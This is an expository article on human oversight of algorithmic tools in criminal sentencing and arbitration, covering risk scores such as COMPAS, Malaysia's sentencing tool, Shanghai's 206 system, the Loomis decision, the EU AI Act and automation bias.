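# Human oversight in machine-assisted criminal sentencing and arbitration

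## What machines do in sentencing and arbitration, and what oversight means

In machine-assisted sentencing and arbitration, human oversight is a judge's or arbitrator's review of computer output that bears on a case. In criminal courts, the output is usually a numerical estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Some courts also use software that proposes a sentence or writes part of a judgment. In arbitration, a private alternative to the civil courts, parties can now obtain an award that an AI system drafted and a human signed. Nearly every rule on the subject gives the decision to a person, but how far that person actually decides depends on where the output enters the procedure and what the person does with it.

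### From conviction to sentence

The U.S. federal courts are a convenient example because their procedure is public and fairly rigid. After a guilty plea or verdict, a probation officer investigates the defendant and the offence. According to U.S. Courts' *Presentence Investigations*, the officer interviews the defendant about family, schooling, work, health, drugs and money, checks the answers with relatives and employers, and writes a presentence report that includes a recommended sentence. The defence and the prosecutor then check the report for mistakes. Under a timetable from the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, they receive the report 35 days before sentencing and have 14 days to object. A week before the hearing, the officer sends the judge the report and any unresolved objections.

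At the hearing, the judge rules on those objections and works out the sentence in two steps, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026). First, the judge finds an offence level from 1 to 43 and a criminal history category from I to VI. Together these determine which box of a 258-box table applies. The box gives a range of months for a typical case, and the judge considers whether the facts call for a higher or lower range. Second, the judge tests the result against factors that Congress wrote into law. The guidelines have been advisory since 2005, and in 2024 judges moved away from the first step's result in about 33% of sentences. Federal judges were therefore already working from an advisory range calculated by formula, and often moving away from it, before anyone added a risk score.

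The judge must also give reasons in open court. According to an appeals court decision reported by Criminal Legal News in *District Court's Failure to Offer Explanation for Its Sentence Constitutes Plain Error*, this duty exists so that the defendant learns the reasons for the sentence, a higher court can review it, and the public can follow what happened. The defendant then has 14 days to file a notice of appeal.

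In England and Wales, the pre-sentence report informs the court but does not indicate the sentence, as Lord Justice William Davis stressed when he chaired the Sentencing Council. A machine-generated number in one of these reports would therefore affect the sentence less directly than the same number in an American report, which recommends a sentence.

### From agreement to award

In arbitration, the parties agree by contract to take their dispute to a private arbitrator, or a panel of three, instead of a court. The arbitrator is usually a retired judge or a lawyer, according to *Arbitration Defined*, from the arbitration provider JAMS, and the parties often choose one with expertise in the subject. They present their cases in person, by telephone or on documents alone, and sometimes submit further written arguments afterwards. The arbitrator then closes the hearing and writes an award, as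 Pepperdine Law's *Demystifying the Arbitration Process* describes.

Courts review arbitration awards only narrowly. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court "must" confirm an award unless a ground in the statute applies, as a Supreme Court text on FindLaw explains. The U.S. Code's *Same; vacation; grounds; rehearing* (2024) lists the grounds for setting an award aside, including corruption, fraud, evident partiality, refusing to hear material evidence, and exceeding the arbitrator's powers, but not ordinary mistakes of fact or law. A defendant can challenge a wrong score before the hearing, at the hearing and on appeal, but a party whose arbitrator signs a mistaken draft may have no way to challenge the mistake. Oversight in arbitration therefore depends mostly on the arbitrator's own reading of the draft.

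### Scores, recommended sentences and drafts

A sentencing-support tool is software that gives a court, prosecutor or probation officer a risk score, a recommended sentence or a list of similar cases for use in sentencing. The best-known kind is the risk assessment tool, which estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date.

People often call these tools "AI", which suggests something more elaborate than most of them are. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, find that most tools in use rest on old statistical methods. In simplified form the calculation is

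score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a recorded fact, such as age or the number of earlier convictions, and each w is the weight that the designers gave it. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an American tool for decisions on release before trial, uses nine such facts, with weights that seem to come from a regression and that the designers rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring. COMPAS, a commercial tool, keeps its workings largely private, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to the same structure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one real-world tool built on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

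The most visible examples of machine-recommended sentences are in China. The Blavatnik School of Government's *China*, a survey of AI in that country's criminal justice system, describes software for drunk-driving cases. The judge selects factors such as blood alcohol level and the damage caused, and the software shows the average sentence in similar past cases. Shanghai's 206 System extracts sentencing circumstances from case files and recommends sentences based on past cases.

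The remaining kind of output is prose. An AI-drafted decision is a judgment or arbitral award, all or part of which was first written by a language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly computing a likely continuation of the text so far. Courts had also automated some drafting with other techniques. The High People's Court of Hainan reports that a system that extracts key facts and helps write the text cut the time per judgment by more than 50%. That figure doesn't measure whether the judgments are right.

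A weighted sum and a draft go wrong in different ways, so a reviewer has to check them differently. With a weighted sum, the reviewer can confirm each input (such as whether an earlier conviction is really this defendant's), redo the addition, and ask what relevant facts the formula omits. But even if the score is computed correctly, no one can confirm the prediction itself from the file. That takes studies of many people, and these show modest performance. A review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that sentencing tools had AUC values between 0.57 and 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. The AUC is the probability that a tool ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffended above one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

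A draft can contain an invented precedent or leave out a party's best argument and still read smoothly. With no calculation to redo, the reviewer has to trace each statement back to the file or the law, then read the file to find what the draft left out. That takes far longer than checking nine inputs. No later event, such as a rearrest, settles whether the draft was correct either, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the legal correctness of an opinion is intrinsically hard to measure.

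### A scale of human authority

Systems differ in how much they leave for a person to decide. Five steps cover the range:

1. The machine informs. A tool such as the LSI-R, a risk questionnaire in wide use for sentencing and probation, yields a score, and the judge decides what follows from it.
2. The machine recommends. China's Xiao Baogong system suggests a penalty, which judges and prosecutors may ignore.
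3. The machine drafts and a person signs. One arbitral program works this way: it drafts a recommended award, which a human arbitrator revises if needed and issues, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*.
4. The machine decides and a person reviews on request. Imagine a traffic court where software sets the fine and a magistrate sees the case only if the driver objects.
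5. The machine decides finally. Imagine two companies that agree to accept a program's award with no arbitrator and no review.

The further down the scale a system is, the less a person has to do before its result takes effect. A judge who receives a score must still decide the sentence, while one who receives a draft only has to sign it. In the imagined traffic court, the machine's fine stands without any action by a judge, and the driver has to start any review.

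*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses related terms. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, a human "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Here, human in the loop means a design in which a person must act on the machine's output before it takes effect, which covers the first three steps. This guarantees less oversight than it may seem to, because a person can meet the requirement just by signing.

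### Authority on paper and review in practice

The scale describes nominal oversight, the review and authority that the rules or the design give to a person. Effective oversight is review that would change the outcome when the machine's output is wrong, and a system with strong nominal oversight can still have little of it.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, describes two cases that show the gap. Police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to find overpayments, staff were formally responsible for validating each debt notice. Many processed the notices without proper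 review, under targets that rewarded volume. Robodebt formally belonged at the third step of the scale, but for many welfare recipients it must have worked much more like the fourth. HART is less clear-cut, since officers may have followed the tool because they thought it was right.

How often a reviewer agrees or disagrees with a machine proves little about the quality of the review. An override is a decision that departs from the machine's recommendation, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that a reviewer overrides. Suppose a machine produces 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewer A corrects 12 of the wrong outputs and spoils 8 of the right ones, while Reviewer B corrects 4 and spoils 16. Both have an override rate of 20%. But the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, is 60% for A and 20% for B. The false-override rate, the share of right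 outputs that a reviewer changes for the worse, is 10% for A and 20% for B. A's review reduces the number of wrong outcomes from 20 to 16, while B's raises it to 32, which is worse than having no reviewer.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly distinguish detecting errors from the more demanding goal of "synergy", where people correct bad outputs and leave good ones alone well enough that person and machine together outperform either alone. Courts that adopt a tool tend to hope for synergy, but they cannot tell from the catch rate alone whether they have it.

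To be more like A, a reviewer needs to meet the four conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024): power to affect the result, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct (including the ability to keep paying attention), and intentions that fit the role. In practice, a judge or arbitrator needs five things to meet these conditions.

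The reviewer needs information independent of the machine, above all the case file. An explanation from the system is a doubtful substitute. EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments, some with a program's advice. The clinicians chose significantly less accurately when the advice was wrong and came with a limited but easily readable explanation.

Reviewers also need time, and of their needs this one conflicts most with the reason for buying the system. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) proposes limiting reviewers' workload per shift and giving them no other duties during review. If a court adopts a drafting tool to halve the time per judgment, somebody should ask how much of the remaining time is spent on checking.

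Competent oversight requires knowing the tool as well as the law, because a judge who is expert in sentencing may still not know which facts a score leaves out. The Basque courts use a questionnaire that estimates the risk of severe partner violence, and EDPS reports that judges and police often lacked the training to interpret its results.

People need more than formal permission to be free to disagree with an algorithm. Advisers in Poland's job centres were formally allowed to change an algorithm's classification of a jobseeker, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. Judges generally have stronger protection than job-centre staff, but a court in China's Jiangsu province runs a platform that compares the actual sentence with a predicted one and triggers a warning when the gap passes a fixed threshold. Whether a judge there is free to depart from the prediction depends on who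 receives the warning and what they do with it.

Finally, reviewers need a reason to read closely. If nearly every output is acceptable, careful reading seldom turns up a problem, and people stop doing it. The EDPS checklist suggests planting errors at intervals and recording how operators respond. Incentives can also lead reviewers to put other goals ahead of fairness. EDPS recounts field experiments in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending showed no tendency to prefer a fair system's recommendations to an unfair one's, and tended to put their company's interests first. Pressure to clear a backlog could plausibly affect a court in a similar way, though the experiments did not test judges.

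### Automation bias and anchoring

A reviewer who has all of this can still fail because of automation bias or anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other information. In a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, which *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors made with AI assistance. Anchoring is the tendency for a number seen first to pull later judgments toward it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list controlled experiments that found anchoring in jurors and professional judges.

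Automation bias and anchoring are easy to confuse, but they call for different precautions. Automation bias is a failure to check the machine's output, so requiring the reviewer to open the file should help. Anchoring can survive a careful reading of the file, because the machine's figure has already shaped what seems like a reasonable sentence. The obvious precaution is to have the judge note a provisional view before seeing that figure. Neither habit should be assumed of any particular court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi read the available field evidence as showing no general over-reliance by judges on risk tools. That evidence comes overwhelmingly from the United States and from the use of risk scores rather than machine-written drafts.

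### The order of an assessment

Someone assessing a particular system should first trace how its output reaches the judge, since a judge cannot review a score that a probation officer has already included in a recommendation. The assessor should then read what the law reserves for a human, and next check how often judges depart from the machine's output and whether the departures help. Those figures cannot show whether reviewers notice mistakes, so the assessor should also test reviewers on cases with known errors. For an AI-drafted judgment, the assessor should examine the drafts, edits and logs, which may show whether the judge controlled the text. Arbitration needs a separate assessment because the parties consented to the process and the courts will rarely correct the result. The assessor can then decide how much review a class of cases needs and whether the people available can provide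 it.

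## Tracing how a tool's output reaches the sentencing judge

A tool's output has often changed form by the time of the hearing. A probation officer may have turned a score into a paragraph of a report, or a prosecutor may have turned a predicted sentence into a proposal, without mentioning the software.

### How to map the route

The easiest way to start is to follow one closed case from the first fact somebody typed in to the sentence the judge pronounced. Manuals and suppliers' diagrams help, but they describe the route the designers intended, and staff may follow a different one. A busy prosecutor might run the tool before reading the file, for example, so it also helps to watch people use the system.

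A handover is any point where the output, or something that a person wrote after seeing it, passes to someone else. At each handover, the assessor should answer the same questions:

1. What is the output at this point: a number, a range, a list of past cases, or a person's recommendation that draws on one of these?
2. Who sees it first?
3. What else does that person see, and did they form a view of the case beforehand?
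4. Can they correct an input, change the result or leave it out, and does doing so cost them anything?
5. Do the judge and the defence know that someone used the tool?

The answer to the last question is a matter of degree. A defence lawyer may know only that the tool exists, or may know that the prosecutor ran it in this case. It is better if the lawyer can see the result and the inputs, or can run the tool again with different inputs.

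The handover to examine most closely is when the output changes form, such as when an officer turns a score into the recommendation that "a substantial prison term is appropriate". Someone who receives the score can check the facts that went into it, but a judge who receives only the recommendation can't recalculate anything and can only ask the officer for reasons.

### Sabah and Sarawak: from the screen to the magistrate

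In Sabah and Sarawak, two Malaysian states on Borneo, the magistrate enters the data into the sentencing tool and receives the result directly. *Artificial intelligence is helping courts in Sabah decide jail time* (Ker, 2020) reported that the tool's recommendations drew on cases from 2014 to 2019 and at first covered only drug possession and rape.

The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders* describes the first hearing, in February 2020. A 26-year-old man pleaded guilty to possessing 0.16 grams of methamphetamine. His lawyer asked for a good-behaviour bond, and the prosecutor asked for prison as a deterrent. The magistrate then opened the program on a large screen in the courtroom and entered the weight of the drug, whether the man had previous convictions, and his occupation, marital status and age. The program recommended nine months in prison. The magistrate asked the man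 whether he still wished to plead guilty, and he said he did. She also invited both sides to comment on the recommendation. Both stood by their earlier submissions, and she imposed nine months.

This procedure is fairly open. The magistrate had heard both sides before she saw the number, and everyone in the room saw it when she did. It is less clear how they could use it. The magistrate explained that the recommendation rested on "a higher estimated probability of 52.56%", but the newspaper does not report her explaining what the percentage measured. If it was the estimated chance of prison rather than a lighter penalty, the two outcomes were rated almost equally likely, and a lawyer asking for a bond would have wanted to argue the point. If it was the chance of nine months rather than another prison term, it had little to do with the bond.

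The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026) describes three later decisions, the first of them from the same magistrates' court. Together with the first hearing, they give this picture:

| Case | Offence | Recommended | Imposed | On appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Kota Kinabalu hearing (2020) | 0.16 g of methamphetamine | 9 months | 9 months | No appeal reported |
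| *Denis* (2020) | 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months | High Court reduced it, without explanation |
| *Adrian Kheung* (2021) | Voluntarily causing hurt | Fine of RM800 to RM1,000 | Fine of RM1,800 | No appeal reported |
| *Sukerdi* (2025) | 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months | High Court upheld it |

Magistrates followed the tool's recommendation in two of the four cases and went above it in the other two. In *Denis*, the court said it wanted to send a clear message to other offenders, a kind of consideration that could not come from the magistrate's entries about the defendant. These magistrates were evidently able to depart from the recommendation, but four cases that happened to attract attention can't establish how often magistrates do so.

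The drug cases also show how hard it is to check a recommendation from its inputs alone. The tool recommended a month more for 0.01 grams than for sixteen times that amount. An earlier conviction, for example, might justify the difference. The defendant in *Denis* was also older, at 43 according to SAYS's *A Malaysian Court Just Used Artificial Intelligence To Sentence 2 Drug Offenders*. But unless the court can see how much weight the tool gave each input, it cannot tell whether the extra month came from a conviction, his age or marital status, or a quirk in the data.

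The natural way to check the tool's output is to read similar cases, but the tool is meant to make that unnecessary. In GovInsider's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*, the judge Abang Iskandar explains that reading past case files takes at least an hour, while the program needs a few minutes. According to Ker, David Wong, then chief judge of Sabah and Sarawak, told reporters that a magistrate would no longer have to look up previous cases during submissions. A magistrate who skips that reading still has the file and the lawyers' arguments, but has no independent idea of the usual sentence.

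Even on this short route, the defendant sees the output before the magistrate passes sentence. Wong praised the first hearing because the accused could make an informed decision about his plea. The Sarawak Tribune also quoted an official explanation that lawyers and defendants would learn the likely outcome in advance and then choose how to plead. This helps a defendant if the forecast is accurate. But if the magistrate followed the same procedure in *Denis*, the defendant confirmed his plea after seeing a forecast of ten months and then received twelve.

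Hamid Ismail, the defence lawyer at the first hearing, argued that using the tool breached the constitutional rights to liberty and equal treatment. He also told MalaysiaNow (2022) that there had been no proper consultation and that the criminal procedure code did not provide for AI in court. The High Court gave no reasons when it shortened the sentence in *Denis*, so the reduction does not settle whether he was right.

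In July 2021, the federal judiciary announced a phased extension of the tool to the lower courts of Peninsular Malaysia, where magistrates enter similar facts, plus nationality, and receive a recommended range. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, the algorithm produces this range by analysing past sentences from Sabah and Sarawak. A magistrate in Kuala Lumpur may therefore be comparing a defendant with people sentenced in another part of the country. The Star's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022) reported that the national trial was due to end in April 2022, with no clear account of how courts would use the tool afterwards. The tool still appears to be in use. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) treats it as a current subject of research, and the *Sukerdi* appeal dates from the same year. As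 of July 2026, the government called the tool's output a non-binding guideline, but Malaysia had no AI-specific rules for criminal proceedings and no mandatory training for the magistrates who use the tool.

### COMPAS: through the probation officer

The results of COMPAS, a commercial American risk assessment tool, usually reach the judge through a probation officer or other corrections worker, who completes a questionnaire from criminal records, an interview and the defendant's own answers. One widely published version has 137 questions, on subjects ranging from earlier arrests to family history and friends' drug use. Not every answer is used in every score, so a reviewer who finds a mistake also needs to know which scores it affects.

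The software then produces scores from 1 to 10 for different kinds of risk. These are deciles, which rank the defendant against a comparison group. Someone with an 8 scored higher than roughly 70% of that group. A reader who sees only a bar chart could easily mistake an 8 for an 80% chance of reoffending.

The officer normally sees the tool's result first and can compare it with the rest of the presentence investigation. The officer can correct a wrong entry but can't inspect or change the tool's weights. The next step is the presentence report. In Wisconsin, whose supreme court limited the use of the scores in *State v. Loomis*, the report can include the COMPAS results, so the judge and the defence know that someone ran the tool. The defence can dispute a wrong entry but can't test how much it added to the score.

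When the report also recommends a sentence, the score can reach the judge twice, once as a chart and again, less visibly, through the recommendation of an officer who has read the chart. Suppose an officer would have proposed three years, saw a score of 8, and proposed four. A conscientious judge might disregard the chart, start from the officer's four years, and never learn that the score had added a year. An assessor could look for this effect in a sample of cases by having officers write down a recommendation before they run the tool and comparing it with the one they send to court.

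### The 206 system: through the prosecutor and the plea

Of the three systems, Shanghai's 206 system has the longest route to the judge. The city's High People's Court developed it with the technology company iFlytek, and more than 400 officials from the courts, the prosecution service and the police advised the programmers, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. An early aim was to check that each case file contained the required evidence. The system has since reached its fourth version, and it recommends sentences to prosecutors as well as judges.

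Wu and Lin's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* describes how a prosecutor uses the tool. The prosecutor enters the details of a case, and a model trained on past verdicts searches for similar cases. The model uses more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. The prosecutor receives the similar cases, a suggestion on whether to detain the suspect, and a likely sentence.

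The defendant may be the next person to see the predicted sentence. About 87% of Chinese criminal cases go through a plea leniency procedure, in which a defendant who admits guilt and accepts punishment can receive a lighter sentence. Wu and Lin report that prosecutors may show defendants the prediction during plea negotiations. A prosecutor might use it to bargain, telling a defendant that the system predicts three to five years and offering to recommend the lower end in return for a plea. The defendant then has to decide whether to believe the prediction.

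The prosecutor then sends the court a recommended sentence, as Chinese prosecutors are required to do (Guo and Yang, 2025, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System*). In plea leniency cases, the judge thus receives a public official's proposal that the defendant has agreed to and that courts should generally adopt under the law. If the judge has doubts and consults the 206 system, the result may well match the proposal, but this is hardly independent confirmation when the proposal came from the same system.

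Whether the defence can see the system depends on the function in use. *China uses AI assistive tech on court trial for first time* (Jiang, 2019) describes the 206 system displaying evidence on a courtroom screen when the judge, the prosecutor or the defender asks for it. For sentencing recommendations, however, Wu and Lin found that defence lawyers have no access to the system, cannot challenge its algorithms and often don't know that the prosecution is using it. Watching only the 2019 trial would therefore have misled an assessor about disclosure.

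### What the Shanghai acceptance rates can mean

Wu and Lin also compared cases with and without AI assistance, using data from Shanghai's prosecution service. Cases with assistance took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it.

This is a large difference, but it is hard to interpret. In summarising their research, Wu and Lin give neither the number of cases nor the period, and they do not say how prosecutors came to use the tool in some cases and not in others. The difference could therefore come entirely from the mix of cases. To use invented figures, suppose judges accept 80% of recommendations in simple cases and 50% in complicated ones, whether or not anyone used AI. If simple cases made up 86% of the AI-supported group and 52% of the other group, the acceptance rates would be exactly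 75.8% and 65.6%. Simple cases are also quicker, so the same imbalance could account for some or all of the time saved. It would not be surprising if prosecutors found the tool most useful for routine thefts.

If the two groups were comparable, the tool may have improved prosecutors' recommendations, in the sense of bringing them closer to the sentences that judges finally impose. Guo and Yang describe this as the purpose of AI in this work. A model that learns from past judgments should be good at this, but it would also reproduce any habitual harshness in those judgments, and judges would go on accepting the result because it matched what they were used to.

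Or judges may have deferred more. A judge who knows a recommendation came with data on similar cases may hesitate to reject it, or may check it against the same system. Better prediction and greater deference would both raise the acceptance rate, so they can't be told apart from the rate alone. Distinguishing them would require similar cases, preferably assigned to the tool at random, and a record of the sentence each judge had in mind before seeing the prosecutor's proposal.

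### Reviewing a proposal that the tool has already shaped

With both COMPAS and the 206 system, the probation officer or prosecutor is most exposed to the output, because they see it first and base their own writing on it. Safeguards that apply only to the judge therefore take effect after someone else has already relied on the output. China's top court, for instance, tells judges that AI may only assist them, but a judge can follow that rule and still adopt a proposal that a prosecutor took from the system.

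Wu and Lin's fieldwork suggests that once prosecutors had seen the tool's recommended sentence, they struggled to depart from it, even when the facts of the case might have justified doing so. The prosecutor's recommendation can then influence the judge. Lin et al. found that prosecutors' recommendations in China had an anchoring effect on the prison terms, fines and probation periods that judges imposed, though a defence lawyer's presence might weaken it. The plea leniency system gives these recommendations extra weight, and *Conflict or cooperation* (2025) describes a shift in power from judges to prosecutors since the system entered the criminal procedure law in 2018.

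When a prosecutor and then a judge each adjust the figure they receive, the sentence can look carefully reviewed even if the tool's prediction still anchors it. Suppose the system predicts 36 months, the prosecutor proposes 34, and the judge imposes 32. If the judge would have chosen 24 months from the file alone, most of the system's influence remains despite both changes. An assessor who checks only whether the judge changed the prosecutor's figure would record this as independent judgment.

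Responsibility can also become unclear along the same route. Wu and Lin warn that after a mistaken sentence, people can blame the algorithm, its developer, or the prosecutor or judge who relied on it. The map can help if it shows, for each handover, who had the power to correct the output and what information they would have needed. It should also record what people could lose by disagreeing with the output. Guo and Yang describe a prosecution system in Jiangsu province that drafts sentencing recommendations and also generates performance results for each prosecutor, which managers can use in decisions on promotion. They do not say that the system penalises prosecutors for rejecting its drafts, but a prosecutor who doesn't know how it calculates those results might avoid rejecting drafts in case it does.

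Wu and Lin propose that judges form an initial opinion before they consult the AI and that the defence have access to the same tools. The first measure fits the Malaysian courtroom well, where the magistrate could note a provisional sentence after the submissions and before opening the program. In Shanghai, the prosecutor would have to note one before running the system, and the judge before reading the prosecutor's proposal, which may be awkward if the proposal arrives with the file. The defence would also need access early. If lawyers can test the prediction only at the hearing, they will be too late to advise clients who have already pleaded guilty because of it.

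## Finding what the law reserves to a human judge

Once assessors know who sees a tool's output and when, they can turn to the law. The easiest approach is to ask, in order, whether the court may use the tool, how much weight it may give the output, what the reviewer must be able to do, and what happens if nobody does it. A rule that only a judge may pass sentence settles just a small part of these questions.

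### Whether the court may use the tool

Some American judges must consider risk assessments at sentencing. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), probably the best-known decision on risk scores at sentencing, lists several state laws on the subject. Kentucky's judges had to consider the risk assessment in the presentence report, and Oklahoma required an assessment before an offender could qualify for any community punishment. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012, and the question in *Loomis* was whether a sentencing judge could constitutionally consider the result.

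Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still consider the dismissed charges at sentencing. The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still cited the scores as "factors in determining the appropriate sentence". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to eleven years, six of them in confinement.

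Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said that he couldn't check its accuracy because the developer kept the formula secret, that it described a group rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that he could verify the 21 questions and answers in the COMPAS report and argue that other evidence made the score misleading. It also reasoned that a sentence could still be individual if the score was only one of several factors, and that a formula that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women because they reoffend at different rates. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, and the court did not decide whether one would have succeeded.

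The court's answer on secrecy is the least convincing. Loomis could confirm that he had twelve earlier arrests but not learn how much they had affected his score. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had also refused to let the developer file a brief.

The decision binds only Wisconsin's courts, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review it in 2017.

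The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts systems by their purpose. Article 5 bans predictions of a person's offending that rest solely on profiling or personality traits. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, read that ban as covering a reoffending tool that operates without any human assessment. Most other tools that bear on a sentence are "high-risk", which means courts and agencies may use them subject to conditions. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 8(a) covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts, as well as similar systems in alternative dispute resolution. Point 6(d) covers reoffending scores made for law enforcement authorities.

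An assessor needs to know which point applies, because the Act places duties on the "deployer", the body that uses the system under its own authority. The deployer is presumably the court if a magistrate runs the tool in the courtroom, but more likely the probation service if a probation officer runs it and puts the score in a report. In the second case, the officer may be the human overseer that the Act requires, while the sentencing judge has no oversight role under it.

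A high-risk system stays high-risk even if a human makes the final decision, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard finds this principle in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), the draft has no timetable for adoption and will not be binding even when final.

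A supplier may still qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3), which covers a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. The system must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. A program that checks the citations in a finished judgment would have a good claim to the exemption. The Jiangsu platform that warns of unusual sentences would have a weaker claim, because a judge who expects the warning may adjust the sentence to avoid it.

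The Article 6(3) exemption does not cover profiling, as Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes. A reoffending score uses personal data to predict how a particular person will behave, which is profiling almost by definition. Suppliers of risk assessment tools therefore have little to gain from the exemption and are more likely to argue that their product isn't AI.

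### Whether a simple formula counts as AI

The Dutch probation service uses OxRec partly to advise judges. The tool estimates the risk of reoffending from facts such as age, sex and earlier convictions. In February 2026 the country's justice inspectorate concluded that OxRec is a high-risk AI system. Its developers had used the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners to calculate how much each fact should count, and the inspectorate regarded this as machine learning. The inspectorate concluded that three tools for assessing male sex offenders (STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007) are not AI systems, because people had devised their scoring rules.

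The dispute is over one element of the Act's definition, under which an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate an output. Bijlsma and colleagues find the inspectorate's reasoning plausible but far from certain. OxRec's developers chose which facts to include and how to combine them, and used Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s, only to set the weights. A neural network can also learn from the data that young defendants with many convictions form a separate group. But complexity alone can't mark the boundary, because computer scientists routinely describe comparably simple methods, such as those in spam filters, as machine learning.

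Bijlsma and colleagues are less persuaded by the distinction between OxRec and the other three tools. The Act leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people, but Bijlsma and colleagues think this exclusion was meant for software that sorts or filters a database. The three sex-offender tools also rest on statistical research. A tool that someone completes on paper would still fall outside the Act because it isn't a machine-based system.

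A broad reading of "infers" extends the Act even to ordinary statistics in schools, banks and hospitals. A narrow reading may exclude formulas that affect a person's liberty, although Annex III names that use. Bijlsma and colleagues don't choose between the two readings, and expect that the EU's Court of Justice will have to settle the question.

The outcome matters a great deal for sentencing because most tools in use there are weighted sums. The American PSA, with its rounded weights, would be a difficult case under the inspectorate's approach. Until the Court rules, a European court would be prudent to treat any software that calculates a reoffending score as covered. If such software turns out not to be covered, the court will have done some unnecessary paperwork and trained a few people unnecessarily.

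### How much the output may count

In *Loomis*, the court allowed COMPAS scores at sentencing but limited their use. A judge may consider a score when diverting a low-risk offender from prison, assessing whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, or setting the conditions of that supervision. The score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether community supervision would be safe. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

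These limits are hard to apply together, because diverting an offender from prison is a decision about whether that person goes to prison. A judge might reconcile them by settling on prison for other reasons and only then considering whether a low score justifies suspending the term. But the score would still make the difference, because an otherwise identical offender with a high score would go to prison.

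In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack distinguished more sharply between permitted and forbidden uses of a score. A judge may "consider" it, weighing it with everything else, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. The distinction is clear enough in principle, but an observer can't easily tell which a judge has done, because the written reasons could be the same in either case.

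The court also required written warnings in any presentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment. Besides the limits on use, they must tell the judge that:

- the developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk;
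- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
- the tool's intended use was in corrections, for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, rather than at sentencing.

The court expected the warnings to help judges give a score the right weight, and said the warnings should change as new research appeared. But none of them shows a judge how much to adjust a score. A judge who reads that the score may be unfair to minority offenders still doesn't know whether to treat a Black defendant's 8 as a 7, a 5 or an 8.

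Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They gave 878 American lay people with jury experience fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their decisions on whether to grant bail. They also did not make participants better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Putting the warnings in plainer language and adding that the machine's predictions were not very accurate made essentially no difference.

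Stronger measures changed behaviour, but in the wrong direction. When the researchers combined striking graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers, participants followed the machine less often and were especially likely to reject its advice when it was closer to the truth. The warnings seem to have raised the false-override rate more than the catch rate.

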